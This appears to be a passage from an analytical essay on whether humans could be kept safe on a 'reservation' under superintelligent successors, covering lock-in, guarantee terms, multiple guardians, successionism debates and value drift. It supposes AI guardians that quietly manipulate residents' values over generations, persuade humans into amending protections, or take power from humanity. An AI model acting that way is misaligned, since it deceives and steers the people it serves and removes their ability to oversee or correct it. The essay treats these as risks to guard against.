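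Using an AGI to lock in a guarantee depends on giving it exactly the intended goal, which developers can't yet do reliably. If they got the goal slightly wrong, the copies and checks meant to preserve it would preserve the error too. For humans on a reservation, an error in the definition of "human" or "protect" could be worse than having no guarantee.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. On this definition, an outcome can be locked in even if rulers are free to change course, as long as they are very unlikely to do so. MacAskill describes several other developments that could have this effect. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled his government, police and army with copies of himself. Rulers could design citizens who approved of them, which would make surveillance unnecessary.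 A believer might edit their own brain so that no evidence could shake their faith. Once a civilisation had discovered almost everything it could, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order.

MacAskill isn't certain any of this will happen, but he expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he warns that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a long one. A government secure for ten years might use the time to develop technology that kept it secure for a hundred. A guardian that humans accepted as temporary could therefore become permanent.

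### Guarantees that stop short of full lock-in

One alternative is a guarantee that expires unless the parties renew it. Forethought recommends such terms for major new laws and institutions in general. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

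Regular renewal is useful when the parties don't yet know what they want and have similar bargaining power, but dangerous for a party that keeps getting weaker. A 20-year term would come up for renewal 50,000 times in a million years. Even if successors had a 99.9 per cent chance of renewing it each time, the reservation would probably end within about 14,000 years. Forethought also suggests measuring terms in computation instead of calendar years. Minds that think 1,000 times as fast as humans would experience 20 years in about a week, so humans should insist on calendar years.

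It would be safer for the guarantee to continue unless both sides agreed to change it. The Sioux treaty had a similar rule for surrendering land, and Congress ignored it. A superintelligent protector might not need to break such a rule, because it could persuade the humans to agree.

Several guardians would be safer than one only if defending the humans were easier than attacking them. Suppose each of three guardians has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of turning against the humans. If one loyal guardian is enough to protect them, they are in danger only if all three turn in the same century, and the chance of that is one in a million. If one hostile guardian is enough to destroy them, the risk is almost 3 per cent, so a single guardian would be safer. Guardians with the same design or history might also all turn for the same reason.

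Forethought's essay describes how several powers could make a binding treaty without merging. Each would build its military and police machines to obey the treaty and let the others inspect them. Such a treaty could protect a reservation even if no single state ruled the world. But if nobody could ever leave or amend the treaty, it would amount to lock-in by agreement, and Bostrom would count such a stable alliance as a singleton.

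A right to expand into space would reduce the danger of keeping every human in one place and give a growing population somewhere to go. But Bostrom expects more efficient competitors to reach unclaimed territory first, so the right would be worth little unless some destinations were reserved for humans. Humans who left might also meet beings, such as Moravec's Exes, that never agreed to the guarantee.

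Expansion also makes lock-in harder, because distant colonies could develop new values and return as rivals. In *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Hanson worries that a civilisation determined to prevent this might stay "quiet" and not settle other stars for a billion years. Protecting humans on one planet could then stop everyone else from settling the galaxy. Bostrom proposes instead to give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and pass that desire on. A singleton could delay expansion until it knew how to do this.

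The most promising compromise may be to lock in very little. Bostrom thinks a singleton could limit itself to intervening when something threatened its constitution. It might permanently enforce a single rule against invading or altering the human reservation, while successors stayed free to argue, experiment and change their politics. The enforcer would still have to be stronger than anyone who might break the rule, and the successors would have to trust it not to use that strength for other purposes. A permanent rule could also trap the humans. If they wanted to leave or change the terms, the enforcer would have to decide whether the request was really their own.

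### Should descendants be free to change?

Hanson objects to any attempt to control what descendants will value. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that future machines will literally be humanity's descendants. He writes that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years, and that machines trained to live among people will inherit human laughter, friendship, music and law. He compares fearing them to banning people from leaving Earth because those in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. Before anyone has left, he argues, both groups are future descendants, and people have no general reason to favour either.

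He allows one exception, which is that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their descendants to be poorly suited to space. Holdouts who intend their families to stay unmodified are in a similar position. They can wish the machines well and still want firm guarantees first.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) applies the same view to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training leaves AI with unpredictable goals. He reads them as also claiming that such an AI would probably have no joy of its own. He replies that the same reasoning would count against any descendants changed by culture or natural selection, including biological ones. He doubts that joy is so rare, that later behaviour cannot be predicted at all from training, and that people lose all influence after an early moment. Some critics answer that machines will change much faster, and he replies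 that human culture also changes quickly and that the number of experiences matters more than the number of years.

However, clock time matters to baseline humans. Guardians who thought 1,000 times as fast would live through 80,000 years of their own history during one human lifetime. Even if their values were as steady as human values, people who grew up under a promise might reach old age among guardians who barely remembered it.

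Not every change of values would threaten the humans. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a discussion in which the AI researcher Katja Grace tells Hanson that she wouldn't mind coming to like different foods, but wouldn't want to stop valuing food she enjoys. She worries about machines that want only profit. Hanson replies that people already want profit, and she answers that they mostly want it for the sake of other things, such as being liked. Guardians could likewise change their art, politics and religion many times without harming a reservation, as long as they kept an underlying respect for weaker beings.

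The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues in *An even deeper atheism* that the fear of changed values, taken to its conclusion, would lead each person to trust only their present self with the future. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is "fragile", so that a future could lose nearly all its worth if its rulers' goals lacked a single component. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, they might replay one perfect experience forever. Two people with different goals may act alike in ordinary life but completely differently if they could rearrange galaxies. Carlsmith points out that this applies to humans as well. Some of his friends would happily accept endless repeated bliss, and many people care mainly about themselves and their families.

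Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would do much better with the universe than a machine with an arbitrary goal. In the same series of essays, he also answers Hanson's objection by arguing that if values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards, people who care about the future have a reason to steer it more. Aristotle defended slavery, but if the arguments against it would have changed his mind, later generations improved the world by his own deeper standards. If values change for reasons unrelated to good arguments, earlier generations can't count on such an improvement.

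Humans therefore can't expect any guardian to share their values exactly. They would be safer with a guardian that only had to respect a few clear limits than with one that had to care about exactly the right things.

### The case for worthy successors

Some people go beyond Hanson's tolerance and want machines to inherit the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI could simply remain a tool for human flourishing. The best argument for succession is that value doesn't depend on species, so if machines could live wiser and happier lives than humans, it would be wrong for humans to cling to power.

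In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025), lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an explanation of why the belief that replacing humanity is good or inevitable spreads. He argues that people who build AI while knowing its dangers feel an acute conflict, because almost nobody wants to be the villain. The belief removes the conflict and lets them see themselves as heroes. One reader objected that Kulveit was diagnosing his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. The objection is fair, since comforting beliefs can be true. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about the movement that fears AI.

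His more useful arguments here are the direct ones in an appendix. He thinks supporters of succession often defend the modest claim that some future handover might be good, then act as if they had shown that the handover now approaching is good. He adds that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before making a decision they can't reverse. Machines may also become very persuasive without making any progress in moral philosophy, so people's acceptance of them would prove little. And because most people want their own children to inherit the future, he argues, succession would probably require force or trickery.

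A reservation would answer only some of these objections. It would keep humans alive, and perhaps preserve things about them that nobody yet understands. It wouldn't make the handover reversible, because the people on it would have no means of taking power back, or legitimate, if nobody had asked them.

### Whether the residents would keep human values

Human values would drift even on a reservation, which weakens the hope that it would preserve them for the rest of civilisation to consult. If each 25-year generation kept 99 per cent of its parents' values and had no tendency to return to the original ones, about two-thirds of the original values would remain after 1,000 years and less than 2 per cent after 10,000.

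Real drift would probably be less complete because the residents would have unmodified brains. Sotala lists traits that appear in cultures everywhere, including cooking, gossip, jokes, mourning, music and a sense of right and wrong. Children would probably reinvent these even if their parents had forgotten them. A reservation could therefore preserve human nature quite well, but it would be a poor way to preserve the values of any particular society, such as a commitment to equal rights. Such values have changed a great deal in the last few centuries without any change in the human brain.

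The founders might also differ from humanity as a whole. People who refuse enhancement could be unusually religious, cautious or attached to tradition. Even a representative sample wouldn't agree on a single set of values, as Carlsmith's examples show.

Manipulation is harder to guard against than drift. The guardian would control most of what the residents knew about the outside world, and perhaps their schools, news and entertainment. Kulveit notes that some users of ChatGPT-4o formed emotional dependencies on it and campaigned for AI rights, even though it was much weaker than a superintelligence would be. A guardian could influence residents without lying, by answering some questions more warmly than others and letting the effect build up over generations. After a few centuries, the residents might sincerely hold whatever values were most convenient for the guardian, and outsiders couldn't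 easily tell that this had happened.

Bostrom mentions that an emulation, before modifying its own mind, could make a copy of itself with the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly. A similar safeguard might help humans if successors let a human community veto certain changes to its treatment. For this to work, the successors would have to keep records of what the first residents wanted, leave the community free to educate itself, and bind themselves in advance to respect its decision. The residents might struggle to understand the changes they were voting on, so they could protect their own reservation much better than they could supervise a civilisation.

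### Does survival avert an existential catastrophe?

If a few million humans survived, intelligent life from Earth would not be extinct, but Bostrom also counts a permanent and drastic loss of its potential as an existential disaster. If the Mindless Outsourcers took everything except Earth, the humans might live happily, but nearly all the rest of the future would have no value. Even if humans kept 0.01 per cent of all resources, the other 99.99 per cent would support nobody.

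This conclusion assumes that a much larger civilisation could be much more valuable. Someone might instead think that repeating the best things in life adds little value, so a billion people flourishing for a billion years would achieve most of what is worth achieving. On that view, a well-run reservation in an otherwise worthless universe might not be a drastic loss. Bostrom's 2004 paper takes the opposite view and calls the lost opportunity "tremendous" even if no human dies early.

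The humans' own satisfaction wouldn't settle the question either. *What is lock-in?* describes what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "desired dystopia", a world that people want although it falls far short of what they could have achieved. Ord counts such a world as an existential catastrophe. Humans who were comfortable and had forgotten what humanity gave up could be living in a desired dystopia.

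Conversely, humans could lose control without an existential catastrophe if their successors lived very good lives. MacAskill points out that an AI that took over would probably go on to build a civilisation, so anyone who calls a takeover bad in the long run must think that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. On his estimates, human extinction would also mainly change who lived here. He thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not develop civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and he gives aliens about an even chance of settling this part of space if nobody from Earth did.

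Nobody knows which machines would be conscious, so it may be impossible to tell whether the successors' lives are good. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, argues that machines could behave intelligently without experiencing anything, and that one prominent theory of consciousness implies this even for some brain emulations. He also argues that no experiment could refute the claim that anything that behaves as if it is conscious is conscious. Many philosophers who think machines could be conscious care about how a mind works inside as well as how it behaves, so his argument doesn't refute them. But it gives a reason to keep some humans whatever the machines are like, because if the machines turned out to feel nothing, the lives in the reservation would be the only ones that mattered.

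Hoel thinks keeping humanity human should be as central a goal as avoiding extinction, even if our successors would be happy and conscious. He thinks this partly because being human has moral value of its own and partly because people can't judge societies that are too unlike theirs. A future civilisation passes his "Shakespeare Test" if it still reflects Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate it. A reservation where humans still performed and enjoyed the plays would pass, but Hoel applies the test to the whole civilisation, which might fail.

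His second reason is weaker than his first. If people couldn't judge an inhuman future, they couldn't call it good or bad. This uncertainty is a reason to move slowly while humans can still change course, but it doesn't show that the result would be a catastrophe.

On another view, the loss of human self-rule is itself the catastrophe, however well anyone lives afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues treat permanent disempowerment this way in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People generally think that conquering a country wrongs its citizens even if the conquerors govern better, and here the conquest would last forever. This view and Bostrom's definition give different verdicts on several futures:

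| Future | Is most of the potential value lost? | Do humans lose self-rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans live on a reservation and successors flourish | No | Yes, except perhaps in local matters |
| Humans live on a reservation and the successors feel nothing | Yes, if value grows with resources | Yes, except perhaps in local matters |
| Humans die out and successors flourish | No | Yes |
| Humans govern themselves on Earth but never expand | Yes, if value grows with resources | No |

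A handover that humans freely choose is a problem for the self-rule view. Suppose people spend 1,000 years improving their institutions, study their proposed successors carefully, and then vote to let them govern. They would lose self-rule through their own free decision. Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might reasonably decide to do this, which suggests that he objects mostly to a forced or premature handover. A supporter of self-rule could reply that no generation may give away the freedom of all later ones, much as the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. That would be a reason to give each generation on the reservation a chance to take some powers back, which requires a guarantee that can be changed.
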